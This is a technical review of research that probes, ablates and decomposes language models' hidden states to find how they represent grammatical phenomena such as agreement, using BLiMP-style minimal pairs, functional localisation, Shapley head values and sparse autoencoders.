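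A new sentence with the hidden state (3, 1) becomes (1, −0.5) after the subtraction. Its score is

θᵀx = 2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.5, and σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82

so the probe classifies it as grammatical. The subtraction is essential. With the original values, θᵀx is positive for all four sentences, and the probe would accept every one of them.

Holmes trains its probes for up to 20 rounds. A mass-mean probe needs only two averages, so it has much less capacity to memorise. But it can miss distinctions that a more flexible probe would find, so its failure is weak evidence that the information is absent.

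### Fitting on one phenomenon and testing on another

Li and Kim tested 25 left-to-right models from five families, none of them chatbots, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They first fitted probes on sentences from LI-Adger, a collection of examples from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, and tested the probes on all 67 BLiMP sets. Because LI-Adger mixes many kinds of errors and comes from a different source, a probe can't succeed just by recognising BLiMP's templates.

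They repeated each experiment 100 times with different random samples, usually of 1,600 sentences, and did the same with shuffled labels. A probe counts as successful on a BLiMP set if its average accuracy is significantly higher than with shuffled labels, and by at least five percentage points. The smallest model, Pythia-14m, succeeds on 9 of the 67 sets (13.4%) and Qwen3-14B on 63 (94.0%). All the other models succeed on at least 27.

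The 94.0% is a share of sets, and a set can count with an accuracy of 56%. The signal is widespread, but even in the five models with the strongest results, the probe's average accuracy for English is only about 67%.

The probe does better if it only has to choose between the two sentences of a minimal pair. Li and Kim compared its accuracy on this task with accuracy on the usual BLiMP test, which relies on sentence probabilities. Depending on the model, the probe scores from 13.4 points lower than the probability test to 6.9 points higher, and the comparison is more favourable to the probe in larger models. Some phenomena are easier to detect with the probe in nearly every model, and others with probabilities.

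The second experiment used 40 BLiMP sets that mark the critical word, the one that makes the sentence ungrammatical, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump". Li and Kim fitted a probe on each set and tested it on all 40, giving 1,600 combinations per model. They ran the probes at the critical word, at the final punctuation mark, and at the token just before the critical word, where neither sentence contains an error yet. As expected, the probes found no signal at that earlier token.

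At the final punctuation mark, the share of successful combinations ranges from 7.8% in Pythia-14m to 94.4% in Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the success comes from transfer between different kinds of errors, since the share fell by only 2.2 percentage points on average when Li and Kim left out combinations from the same BLiMP category.

| | Critical word | Final punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop in success rate without same-category combinations | 4.1 points | 2.2 points |
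| Average accuracy advantage within a category | 14.0% | 6.6% |

The second row suggests that the signal is more specific to the type of error at the point where the error occurs, and becomes more general by the end of the sentence. Similar sentence lengths and shared vocabulary explain part of the differences in accuracy. After a statistical correction for these similarities, average accuracy was still well above chance.

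A probe that uses a shared direction for agreement and negative polarity items can detect that a sentence breaks a rule, but not which one. Its success also doesn't show that the model checks both rules in the same way. Two separate mechanisms could each add their result along the same direction, so probes can transfer between phenomena that rely on different units or circuits.

### Probability, plausibility and other languages

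Grammatical sentences are usually more probable than ungrammatical ones, so a probe could pass these tests by detecting probability instead of grammaticality. To rule this out, Li and Kim fitted probes on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of their material and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability would have learned from these examples that less probable sentences are the grammatical ones. Yet average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, and in all but the smallest models, nearly all the probes that had worked before still worked.

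Plausibility is another possible shortcut. Li and Kim used SCaMP, a collection in which each set has a plausible and an implausible version. Every sentence in the implausible version combines verbs with unsuitable nouns, roughly like "The idea ate the table". Probes trained on plausible sentences lost only 1.1 points of accuracy on average when tested on implausible ones.

They also fitted probes on other contrasts, such as true against false statements and possible against impossible events. In 11.5% of cases, these probes succeeded on grammaticality too, so the directions overlap somewhat. Li and Kim then removed the overlap. If φ is the direction for another property, the corrected direction is

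θ − (θ · φ / |φ|²) φ

In the two-unit example, removing φ = (0, 1) from θ = (2, 1) leaves (2, 0), which no longer responds to the second unit. After this correction, the grammaticality probes performed almost as well as before. When Li and Kim instead removed the average direction of 26 other grammaticality probes, performance dropped to chance. This is good evidence that the probes measure something other than general oddness, at least among the properties they tested.

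Li and Kim fitted probes on English and tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin. In the two Llama models, these probes succeeded almost as often as probes fitted on the tested language. In OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, the success rate fell sharply. Li and Kim link the Llama result to training on multilingual text, but Qwen3 was also trained on many languages, so this can't be the whole explanation. The experiment included only the five models with the strongest grammaticality signals, and the other 20 would probably have done worse.

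### Information that a model may not use

None of these controls shows that the model uses the information a probe extracts. In "The sisters of Cheryl bake", the hidden state at "Cheryl" might encode that "sisters" is plural, while the components that determine the verb's form get the number from somewhere else.

If probes reveal the syntactic knowledge behind a model's behaviour, then models whose hidden states contain more recoverable structure should do better on BLiMP. Agarwal and colleagues tested this prediction on 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters, including bidirectional ones.

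Their probes recover dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. In "The cats annoy Tim", "The" depends on "cats", and "cats" and "Tim" depend on "annoy". "The" and "Tim" are therefore three links apart. The main probe learns a matrix B such that

|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² ≈ number of links between words i and j

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden states of the two words. Connecting the words with the smallest predicted distances produces a tree, and the score is the share of correct links it contains. Agarwal and colleagues trained this probe and two variants on about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English, and then applied them to the acceptable sentences in BLiMP.

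They added a control because a model with better hidden states overall might do well on both the probe and BLiMP without any special connection between the two. The control probe predicts how similar two words are according to GloVe, an older system that gives each word one vector regardless of context. This task requires no information about sentence structure.

Across the models, they then fitted

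BLiMP accuracy = β0 + β1 × share of correct links

The main probe's p-values for individual categories include a correction for multiple tests. Adjusted R² is roughly the share of the differences between models that the probe explains, and it can be slightly negative when the probe explains nothing.

| BLiMP sentences | Slope β1 | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
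| Anaphor agreement | 0.165 | 0.019 | 0.268 |
| Subject-verb agreement | −0.108 | 1.0 | 0.007 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | −0.028 | 1.0 | −0.033 |

Anaphor agreement was the only category with a significant result for any of the three syntactic probes. Agarwal and colleagues doubt even this result, because the control probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular forms, which have no obvious connection to its task. A syntactic probe could likewise predict accuracy on a category unrelated to its task.

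They also looked at individual links that should matter for a particular error, such as the one between subject and verb in agreement. They checked whether the probe found the relevant link in the same sentences that the model judged correctly, using the two hardest BLiMP sets for subject-verb agreement and the two hardest for filler-gap dependencies. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40 to 60% of the time for most models, around the 50% expected from two unrelated coin tosses.

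Finally, they compared sentences within each model and found only 8 of the 67 BLiMP sets where at least five models had significantly better trees for the pairs they got right than for those they got wrong.

### How far the objection goes

The regression has limited power. Its slope and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval for the slope of roughly −0.04 to 0.30 on all of BLiMP. At the upper end, a model with ten points more correct links would score three points higher on BLiMP, a modest but real relationship. The comparisons of individual links and sentences use far more data and are stronger evidence.

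A weak correlation also doesn't prove that models don't use the structure. All 32 models might use it equally well and differ on BLiMP for other reasons, such as how well they handle irregular plurals. Much of a dependency tree is also irrelevant to any particular minimal pair. For example, the number of "disgust" in "These casseroles disgust Kayla" doesn't depend on the link to "Kayla". Agarwal and colleagues show that these probe scores are a poor substitute for behavioural tests, but they did not intervene on the models, so they leave open whether the models use the information.

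One reply is that Agarwal and colleagues probed for the wrong thing, since BLiMP tests grammaticality. Li and Kim probe for grammaticality directly, and their results support the claim that the information is present and general. But like Agarwal and colleagues, they changed nothing while the model ran, so their results don't show that the model uses the information. They interpret the differences between their probes and the probability test as a sign that grammatical information in a hidden state doesn't always reach the output, which is close to the objection itself.

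Another reply is that probe scores agree with other benchmarks. Waldis and colleagues found that their ranking of models on reasoning phenomena resembles the ranking on the OpenLLM leaderboard, a collection of question-answering and similar tests, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But larger models tend to do better on both, so the correlation is not evidence that models use the information probes detect. When Waldis and colleagues compared probing with prompted answers on 22 BLiMP datasets, the correlation was only 0.05. This result does not support the objection either, because most of the prompted answers were worse than random guessing, and the models may have failed to follow the instructions.

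Interventions can test whether models use the information that probes find. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Mycal Tucker, Peng Qian and Roger Levy, who altered hidden states to erase the information that a probe had identified. The models' behaviour sometimes changed in the predicted way, but not reliably across models and probes. So models use some of the syntactic information that probes detect, but researchers have to establish this for each phenomenon and model. Even then, an intervention can mislead, as with the SAE feature in Pythia-70m that could make the model produce plural verbs but normally played no part in agreement.

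### Separating syntax from meaning

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, also average hidden states, but at a much larger scale and across all layers. Their main model is DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters. They ask whether a sentence's structure and its meaning occupy separate parts of its hidden states, without distinguishing individual phenomena.

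They isolate structure by averaging the vectors of different sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, such as "We can barely see the stars" and "You could neatly arrange the items". The differences in meaning should largely cancel out. They isolate the meaning of a sentence by averaging the vectors of its translations into six languages, including Turkish and Arabic, so that most of the differences in form cancel out. They call each average a centroid.

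Acevedo and colleagues then remove a centroid from a sentence's vector, which they call ablation, with the same formula that Li and Kim used to correct their direction. This changes only stored vectors, so it doesn't affect the model's output and is not an intervention.

The main measure compares the neighbours of matched sentences among all the other sentences. It is 1 if their nearest neighbours coincide and 0 if the two sets of vectors are unrelated. For sentences with the same structure, similarity exceeds 0.7 in every layer if the vectors preserve word order. For paraphrases, it is low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again in the last layer. This is another reason to be cautious about suites that probe only the last layer.

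Removing the meaning centroid hardly affects the similarity between sentences with the same structure, but removing the structure centroid clearly reduces the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues take this as a sign that meaning depends more on syntax than syntax does on meaning. They suggest that a sentence's structure includes information that its meaning depends on, such as which noun comes before the verb.

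Their two probes do not reproduce the asymmetry. One predicts the sequence of parts of speech, and the other checks whether a sentence's paraphrase is among the three most similar candidates. Each figure comes from the best-performing layer.

| Removed from the vectors | Accuracy on parts of speech | Paraphrase in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Meaning centroid | 0.85 | 0.66 |
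| Structure centroid | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Here, removing structure slightly improves paraphrase search. The probes therefore support a separation in both directions, but the similarity measure supports it in only one. This disagreement makes the claim that syntax is independent tentative, although using the best layer may hide damage in the middle layers.

The evidence for at least a partial separation is stronger, because removing a random centroid had little effect on either probe. But it comes from English sentences of at most ten words, and the two centroids together account for no more than about 40% of the squared length of the vectors in the middle layers. A sequence of parts of speech is also only a rough stand-in for structure. "She opened the box with a key" and "She wanted the box with a ribbon" have the same sequence, but "with a key" modifies "opened" and "with a ribbon" modifies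 "the box". Acevedo and colleagues found that such ambiguity was rare in their material. They have not yet tested whether removing a centroid while DeepSeek-V3 generates text would change the structure or meaning of what it writes.

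## Locating and disabling the units that respond to each phenomenon

Probing does not show whether a model uses the information a classifier finds. For each of the 67 phenomena in BLiMP, Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched seven models for the units that respond most to it, then disabled those units to see whether the model got worse at handling it.

The search method, functional localisation, comes from neuroscience. To find the brain regions that process faces, neuroscientists record activity while people look at faces and at other objects, then select the regions where activity differs most. To find language regions, they compare responses to sentences and to lists of non-words. Badr AlKhamissi and others had already applied this language contrast to models and found that disabling the selected units harmed language performance more than disabling the same number of other units. Kryvosheieva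 and colleagues used a narrower contrast, between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

### How the search works

For each phenomenon, the researchers run a model on the minimal pairs and record the value of every unit in every layer at the last token of each sentence. They drop the sign of each value, so that only its magnitude counts, and compare the two groups of sentences with Welch's t-test:

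t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average magnitudes for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, s₁² and s₂² are the variances, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sentences. If a unit averages 1.2 for 500 grammatical sentences and 1.0 for 500 ungrammatical ones, with a variance of 0.5 in both groups, t is about 4.5. The 1% of units with the highest t form the set for that phenomenon, which is 768 units in GPT2-XL and 1,310 in Mistral-7B.

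The test is simple enough to run hundreds of times, but it misses some units. If a unit switches from +2 to −2 when a sentence becomes ungrammatical, its magnitude stays at 2 and the test shows no difference. Welch's test also treats the two groups as independent, although the sentences come in pairs that share nearly all their words. A paired test could detect weaker signals by subtracting what the two sentences have in common.

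A set also contains fewer separate signals than units. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, so the 500th unit after layer 20 often has a similar value to the 500th unit after layer 19. If one responds to a phenomenon, the other probably does too.

### Whether the same units turn up again

A ranking always has a top 1%, even if the values are noise, so Kryvosheieva and colleagues split the pairs for each phenomenon in half and searched each half separately. Averaged over the seven models, between 63.0% and 95.5% of the units selected in the two searches were the same, depending on the phenomenon, compared with the 1% expected for two random sets.

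As a further control, they took only the grammatical sentences, randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and repeated the search. The overlap fell to 1.03%. Units that simply fluctuate a lot would have turned up in both halves despite the false labels, so such units can't explain the consistency.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues think this control also rules out effects of BLiMP's sentence templates, but that claim is less convincing. Shuffling the labels removes every systematic difference between the two versions of a sentence, including differences unrelated to grammar. In one set of pairs, the unacceptable sentence contains "ever" and the acceptable one contains a word such as "clearly". A unit that responds to "ever" would be found in both halves with the true labels but not with the shuffled ones, just like a unit that responds to the violation.

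Tests on other sentence collections are better evidence. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the search for units that respond to subject-verb agreement on three other English collections, and for those that respond to filler-gap dependencies on one of them. The units they found overlapped with those from BLiMP more than chance would predict (p = 0.03). But this check covers only two of BLiMP's 12 categories, and one of the collections has just 40 pairs.

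### What happens when the units are disabled

For the ablation test, the researchers used 500 pairs to locate the units, then set those units to zero and measured the model's accuracy on the other 500 pairs. Accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 points for equally large random sets of units.

The drop varied widely between models. It was 20.9 points in Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral, but only 0.8 in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, where the effects were also inconsistent. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average drop is 3.9 points. The evidence that these units matter is therefore good for those two models and modest at best for the other five.

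Disabling the units didn't cause larger drops for phenomena with more consistent sets of units either. A unit can respond reliably to a phenomenon without contributing much to the model's judgement.

Some of the weak effects may arise because the search looks for units at the last token, which is usually the full stop. A left-to-right model uses the hidden state there to predict what comes after the sentence, so that state does not affect the probability of the sentence itself. Ablation can therefore lower accuracy only by disabling the same units at earlier tokens. The search can also miss units that respond briefly at the critical word and return to normal by the full stop.

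### The problem with zero

Setting a unit to zero removes its information, but it can also give later layers an input they rarely received during training. If a unit's value is usually around 5, for example, accuracy may fall because zero is so unusual, even if the unit carried nothing the model needed.

Random units are a useful control only if they resemble the selected units in other respects. Random sets spread evenly over the layers, whereas the units for many phenomena cluster near the beginning or the end of the model. If setting units to zero does more damage in some layers than in others, this alone could produce a difference between the two sets. Drawing the random units from the same layers as the selected ones would be a fairer control.

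Kryvosheieva and colleagues also repeated the ablation with smaller and larger sets of units, and with the units set to an average value instead of zero. The figures are average drops in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Ablation | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of units, set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% of units, set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% of units, set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
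| 1% of units, set to a mean | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

Disabling the selected units always does more damage than disabling random ones, but with 5% of units or with mean ablation, disabling random units also causes most of the drop.

Researchers usually address the problem with zero ablation by using mean ablation, which replaces a unit's value with a typical one. However, Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe using a single mean over all units in all layers. In five of the seven models, this mean is almost exactly zero, so mean ablation practically repeats zero ablation, and the two produce nearly identical results, with correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. Using each unit's own mean would address the problem.

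The method has done worse outside grammar. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, applied it to mathematics and to theory of mind, which is reasoning about what other people believe. AlKhamissi had earlier helped introduce the method to language models. The study covers 11 language models and five models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters.

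To find units for theory of mind, the researchers contrasted ten stories about false beliefs with ten about misleading photographs. For mathematics, they contrasted hard and easy sums. They then zeroed the top 1% of units, a random 1%, or the 1% with the lowest activation. Zeroing the top units did not cause a significantly larger drop in performance than both controls on any of the six benchmarks. On a benchmark of mathematical problems, zeroing the low-activation units caused the largest drop. Zeroing the top units from the mathematics contrast impaired theory of mind more than zeroing those from the theory-of-mind contrast.

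These results don't refute the findings on grammar, because they rest on only ten stories per condition, compared with hundreds of BLiMP pairs, and the stories differ in many more ways than a minimal pair does. But they show that a sensible contrast can pick out units that a model doesn't specifically need. Jamaa and colleagues also used the units with the lowest activation as a control, which Kryvosheieva and colleagues did not. This control would also be useful in the BLiMP experiment.

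### Which phenomena share units

Kryvosheieva and colleagues identified a set of units for every phenomenon and compared all 2,211 pairs of phenomena. The highest overlap, 86.05%, is between two tests of whether a determiner and a noun agree in number, one with the error in the noun and the other with the error in the determiner. At the other extreme, one test of subject-verb agreement and one test of island effects share 0.05% of their units.

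No unit in any model belongs to the sets for all 67 phenomena. The most widely shared unit, in Gemma, belongs to the sets for 52. This is evidence against a group of units that handles grammar as a whole, at least among the units that respond most strongly.

The table shows the average overlap between phenomena in the same BLiMP category and between phenomena in different categories. The last column gives the layers where most of the responsive units are, based on a separate search of the outputs of the attention and feed-forward modules.

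| Category | Same category | Other categories | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement | 68.91% | 10.10% | Final |
| Subject-verb agreement | 40.29% | 9.47% | Final |
| Anaphor agreement | 23.10% | 7.78% | Initial and final |
| Ellipsis | 13.64% | 4.50% | Initial |
| Filler-gap dependencies | 13.18% | 5.16% | Initial |
| Control and raising | 13.14% | 6.76% | Final |
| Argument structure | 12.61% | 7.28% | Initial and final |
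| Negative polarity items | 6.78% | 3.45% | Initial |
| Binding | 6.54% | 5.22% | Initial and final |
| Island effects | 4.91% | 2.26% | Initial |
| Irregular forms | 4.32% | 5.65% | Initial and final |
| Quantifiers | 2.14% | 3.02% | Initial |

The three kinds of agreement stand out for their overlap in responsive units. This is partly because some of BLiMP's agreement phenomena are close variants of each other, so a high overlap within determiner-noun agreement is unsurprising. The overlap between different kinds of agreement is more informative, ranging from 15.3% to 23.2%, compared with 5.7% to 8.2% between agreement and everything else. Quantifiers and irregular forms overlap slightly more with other categories than within their own, although the units for each individual phenomenon are consistent. Linguists' categories are therefore a poor guide to which phenomena share their most responsive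 units in these models.

Some pairs of phenomena have extremely low overlap partly because their units are concentrated in different layers. Subject-verb agreement relies mostly on the final layers and island effects mostly on the initial ones, so their sets of units can overlap less than two random sets would.

Earlier work also suggests that agreement is a real category inside models. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) chose units by their causal effect, or how much a change in the sentence alters the output through that unit. It compared several sentence structures that require subject-verb agreement. In layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers, structures the researchers expected to be syntactically similar tended to share more units.

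*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) selected the 30 units with the largest causal effects for each structure in a multilingual version of BERT. The structures shared many of these units with each other, but almost none with two control tasks, one about common word pairs and one about whether a sentence is plausible.

Grammar and meaning are less clearly separated in the newer study. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or a verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changes the meaning but not the grammar. The units that respond to these swaps overlap with the agreement units by 13.3%. They note that this is lower than the overlap between different kinds of agreement, but it is higher than the overlap between agreement and the rest of BLiMP.

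### What low overlap can hide

The fixed 1% threshold selects the same number of units for every phenomenon, regardless of how many the model uses for it. If a model handled irregular verbs with 50 units and quantifiers with 10,000, the procedure would add irrelevant units to the first set and leave out most of the second. The pattern across categories is the same at 0.5% and 5%, so the result for agreement doesn't depend on the exact threshold, but those thresholds don't adapt to the phenomenon either.

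Two phenomena can also share a signal even when their top units overlap little. Probes that Li and Kim fitted on one kind of grammatical error could often detect other kinds when applied at the end of the sentence. A probe adds up contributions from all the units in a hidden state, so it can pick up a shared signal that is too weak in any single unit to place that unit in the top 1%. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overlook such distributed representations.

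They also acknowledge that the comparison across phenomena is correlational. They disabled the units for each phenomenon and tested the model only on that phenomenon. If the units shared by different kinds of agreement serve the same function in each, disabling them should worsen performance on all three kinds and have little effect on quantifiers.

### Russian, Chinese and 57 languages

For other languages, the researchers used only Gemma, the model with the strongest ablation effects in English. They took 45 Russian phenomena from RuBLiMP and 38 Chinese ones from SLING, two collections of minimal pairs like those in BLiMP. The units identified from each half of the data overlapped by an average of 66.0% in Russian and 81.6% in Chinese, compared with 82.5% in English.

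In Russian, agreement between a pronoun and its antecedent forms a coherent group, with an overlap of 45.9% within the category and 20.4% with other categories. Word inflection, with an overlap of 43.8% within the category, and agreement within noun phrases also form coherent groups. Agreement between subject and predicate is barely distinct, with an overlap of 21.4% within the category and 17.2% with others. Agreement is therefore less exceptional in Russian than in English.

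The Chinese results are weaker still. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that different types of agreement again share units, but their figures hardly support this. Phenomena within each type share some units, especially those on number agreement in pronouns, which overlap by 31.8%. Between types, the overlap is at most 2.5%. Agreement between classifiers and nouns shares only 0.5% of its units with the other types, which is below chance and below its overlap with phenomena unrelated to agreement (2.1%). One explanation is that classifiers depend on a noun's meaning, so this kind of "agreement" may be a different process.

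The average overlap with English agreement is 10.0% for Russian and 2.2% for Chinese. To test whether similar languages share more units, the researchers used MultiBLiMP, which has pairs for subject-verb number agreement in 90 languages. Overlap ranges from 71.8% between Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero between Tamil and Breton.

Grammatical similarity could be calculated for 57 of these languages. Across 1,586 language pairs, grammatical similarity and unit overlap have a rank correlation of 0.46. The relationship is real but moderate, and its cause is uncertain. Languages with similar grammar often share ancestry, vocabulary and script, any of which could lead a model to reuse units. The p-value (about 10⁻⁸³) exaggerates the strength of the evidence, because each language appears in dozens of pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

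### Ranking units by selectivity

A unit can score highly on Welch's test even if it reacts to every kind of error. Another group addressed this in 2025 with the Syntactic Sensitivity Index, which Kryvosheieva and colleagues call a selectivity index. They describe it as measuring how strongly a unit's activation distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences for one phenomenon, compared with other phenomena. The Gemma unit that responds to 52 phenomena would probably score poorly, since its response to any one of them is not much stronger than its response to the others.

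Selectivity is the better measure for finding units that specialize in one phenomenon, but a poor one for testing whether phenomena share units, because it gives shared units lower scores.

The group tracked highly selective units through training to see how they emerge. Disabling these units increased the model's perplexity on grammatical sentences, meaning that it predicted their words less well. This confirms that the units matter for language, but it is less specific than a drop in BLiMP accuracy, because many kinds of damage make a model worse at predicting words, including damage that affects both sentences of a minimal pair equally.

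### Shapley values for attention heads

Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, studied attention heads, again with all 67 phenomena. Disabling one head at a time can mislead, because a head may matter only in combination with others. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a team's result fairly among its members by averaging each member's contribution over many possible teams:

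φ(h) = average over sets A of [ V(A with h) − V(A) ]

V(A) is the model's accuracy when only the heads in set A are active. Suppose a model has two heads and scores 50% with neither, 60% with only the first, 50% with only the second, and 80% with both. The first head adds 10 points on its own and 30 if the second is already active, so its value is the average, 20. The second adds nothing on its own and 20 points if the first is already active, so its value is 10. The two values add up to the full 30-point gain. Removing each head separately from the complete model would give drops of 30 and 20, which count the 20 points that require both heads twice.

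BERT and RoBERTa, the two models in the study, have 144 heads each, which gives 2¹⁴⁴ combinations, too many to test. Fekete and Bjerva therefore remove heads in randomly sampled orders. They stop each sequence once fewer than half of the heads remain, and stop sampling a head once they are 90% sure whether it helps or hurts. These shortcuts come from *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022), which used Shapley values to decide which heads to remove from a multilingual model. Averaged over different amounts of pruning, this worked 5.8 points better than removing heads at random, but only 0.6 points better than a ranking based on gradients.

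Fekete and Bjerva measured accuracy with a classifier trained to identify which of two sentences is grammatical, rather than with the usual BLiMP score. They trained it together with a small set of extra weights in the model, using 800 pairs from each phenomenon, and kept 100 to calculate the Shapley values. They argue that such light training only brings out knowledge already in the model. But the training and test sentences come from the same templates, so some heads' values may reflect patterns that the classifier learned from BLiMP.

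Each phenomenon has a profile of 144 values, one per head. Fekete and Bjerva sorted the profiles into ten clusters, and six of the clusters largely match between BERT and RoBERTa. Negative polarity items mostly cluster together, and so do island effects and binding. In RoBERTa, determiner-noun agreement shares a cluster with several kinds of subject-verb agreement, in line with the unit study. BERT's clusters are less tidy, and one contains 25 phenomena from nine categories.

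They also ran a test that the unit study did not include. For each phenomenon, they switched off its ten most valuable heads and measured the effect on all the other phenomena. If the phenomena in a cluster rely on the same heads, this should impair the others in that cluster more than those outside it. In BERT, it clearly did for three of the six clusters they examined. Only two of 125 random groupings showed a significant difference, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The clusters for island effects and quantifiers did not show the effect, although the phenomena within each have similar profiles.

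Like the unit study, this one removes components by setting them to zero. Fekete and Bjerva note that a head's importance is therefore hard to separate from the damage that the zeros cause. Shapley values may make this worse, because calculating them disables many heads at once and takes the model further from its normal state.

The two studies give different results for negative polarity items. The seven phenomena in this category form a fairly clean cluster in the Shapley study, but share only 6.8% of their top units on average in the study by Kryvosheieva and colleagues. The studies used different models and examined different components. Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched attention and feed-forward outputs and found that agreement mainly involves feed-forward units, while negative polarity items, binding and filler-gap dependencies involve attention units. A study of attention heads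 is therefore more likely to find what negative polarity items have in common. Applying both methods to the same model would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of component.

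## Searching sparse autoencoder features for a whole inventory of phenomena

Units and attention heads are parts of a model's architecture, and they may not match any phenomenon that linguists would recognise. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes hidden states with a much larger set of components, each ideally responding to only one thing. In *LinguaLens*, Jing and colleagues searched these components for matches to 145 phenomena, from plural endings to euphemism.

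### Why one unit responds to several things

*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) cites a unit in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such units polysemantic. A common explanation is that a model represents more properties than it has units, so it represents each property as a direction, which is a pattern across many units, and these directions overlap.

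Suppose a hidden state has only two units and the model uses these directions for three properties:

plural = (0.8, 0.6)

past tense = (0.8, −0.6)

politeness = (−1, 0)

The first unit's activation rises for plurals and the past tense and falls for politeness. A researcher who sees only that unit can't tell a plural from a past tense, and setting it to zero damages the representation of all three properties. Each property has a distinct direction, so a method that finds these directions could separate properties that the units mix.

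### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE turns a hidden state h into a long list of activations, one for each entry in its dictionary, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

encoder: a = rule(W h + b)

decoder: ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + c

Each dᵢ is a direction in the hidden state, and aᵢ is how strongly the corresponding SAE feature is active. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions so that ĥ is as close as possible to h. The language model doesn't change, and training uses no linguistic labels.

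The SAE's encoder forces most activations to zero. Solinsky and Pakhomov explain that without this constraint, an SAE with a dictionary much larger than the hidden state could copy each unit into its own entry and leave the rest empty. The reconstruction would be perfect, but the dictionary would add no new information.

*LangFIR* (2026), a study of SAE features for individual languages, describes three common ways to keep activations sparse. The first adds a penalty on total activation during training, which can make the reconstruction less accurate, according to Brinkmann and colleagues. The second, TopK, keeps only the k largest activations. The third, JumpReLU, removes every activation below a learned threshold.

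In the two-unit example, a plural noun might produce the hidden state (1.6, 1.2), which is twice the plural direction. If the encoder multiplies this state by each direction, the results are

plural: 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 2.0

past tense: 0.8 × 1.6 − 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.56

politeness: −1 × 1.6 = −1.6

The past-tense feature gets a positive value only because its direction overlaps with that of the plural feature. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the plural feature, so the decoder returns 2.0 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.6, 1.2), the original hidden state.

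Real SAEs are far larger. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B, the model in LinguaLens, has 4,096 units. The SAE for each layer has more than 259,000 entries, and at most 128 of them are active for any token. SAE reconstructions are also imperfect. When Brinkmann and colleagues intervene on an SAE feature, they change its activation, rebuild the hidden state and add back the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Without this last step, the SAE's errors would also affect the model.

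Because an SAE learns without labels, its features have no names and may not match grammatical categories. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) compared SAE features with known combinations of word and syntactic position, such as "actor" as a subject. Ordinary TopK SAEs matched these combinations less well than SAEs trained with the correct answers. SAEs also find only directions, so they may miss a property that a model encodes in a more complex shape, such as a circle.

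### The LinguaLens inventory

Jing and colleagues covered 99 English phenomena and 46 Chinese ones, with 50 sentence pairs for each, or 7,250 pairs in total. They ran the sentences through Llama-3.1-8B and examined sparse autoencoders for all 32 layers.

The inventory includes many phenomena that BLiMP can't cover, such as promises, euphemism, personification and exaggeration. The Chinese list also has phenomena with no close English equivalent, such as particles that express the speaker's attitude and a construction in which a noun is the object of one verb and the subject of the next.

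The 145 entries cover fewer than 145 distinct phenomena, because the English and Chinese lists share metaphor, politeness and several others, and the Chinese list has two overlapping entries for causative constructions. Most entries also belong to more than one level of linguistic description, including 35 of the 46 Chinese ones. These assignments are not always consistent between the languages. For example, euphemism counts as both semantics and pragmatics in English but only as pragmatics in Chinese.

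An earlier version of the work, *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models* (2025), covered only 18 phenomena but had two additional levels, phonetics and phonology, which the published version drops. It reported perfect scores for vowels, sibilants (sounds such as "s") and stress. Llama takes only text as input, so these scores must reflect written information about sounds. Jing and colleagues interpreted them as knowledge of the phonetic alphabet.

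The earlier version also paired each sentence with two controls. One removed the phenomenon without regard for grammar, as in "The roof the house was damaged in the storm". The other was grammatical but could be a completely different sentence, such as "She is afraid of spiders". When both controls gave the same result, an SAE feature was less likely to be responding to an error or to a change of topic, though this didn't rule out either.

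### Matching SAE features to phenomena

Jing and colleagues start with sentences that contain the phenomenon and record the share in which each SAE feature is active. They discard features that are active in almost any text and look for features that become inactive in the control sentences.

A feature's rank depends heavily on the ranking method. In the earlier version, a useful SAE feature for simile ranked 13th at layer 26 by the share of sentences in which it activated, after 42 background features were removed. It ranked 1,121st by total activation, because a few very strong activations can push an irrelevant feature up the list.

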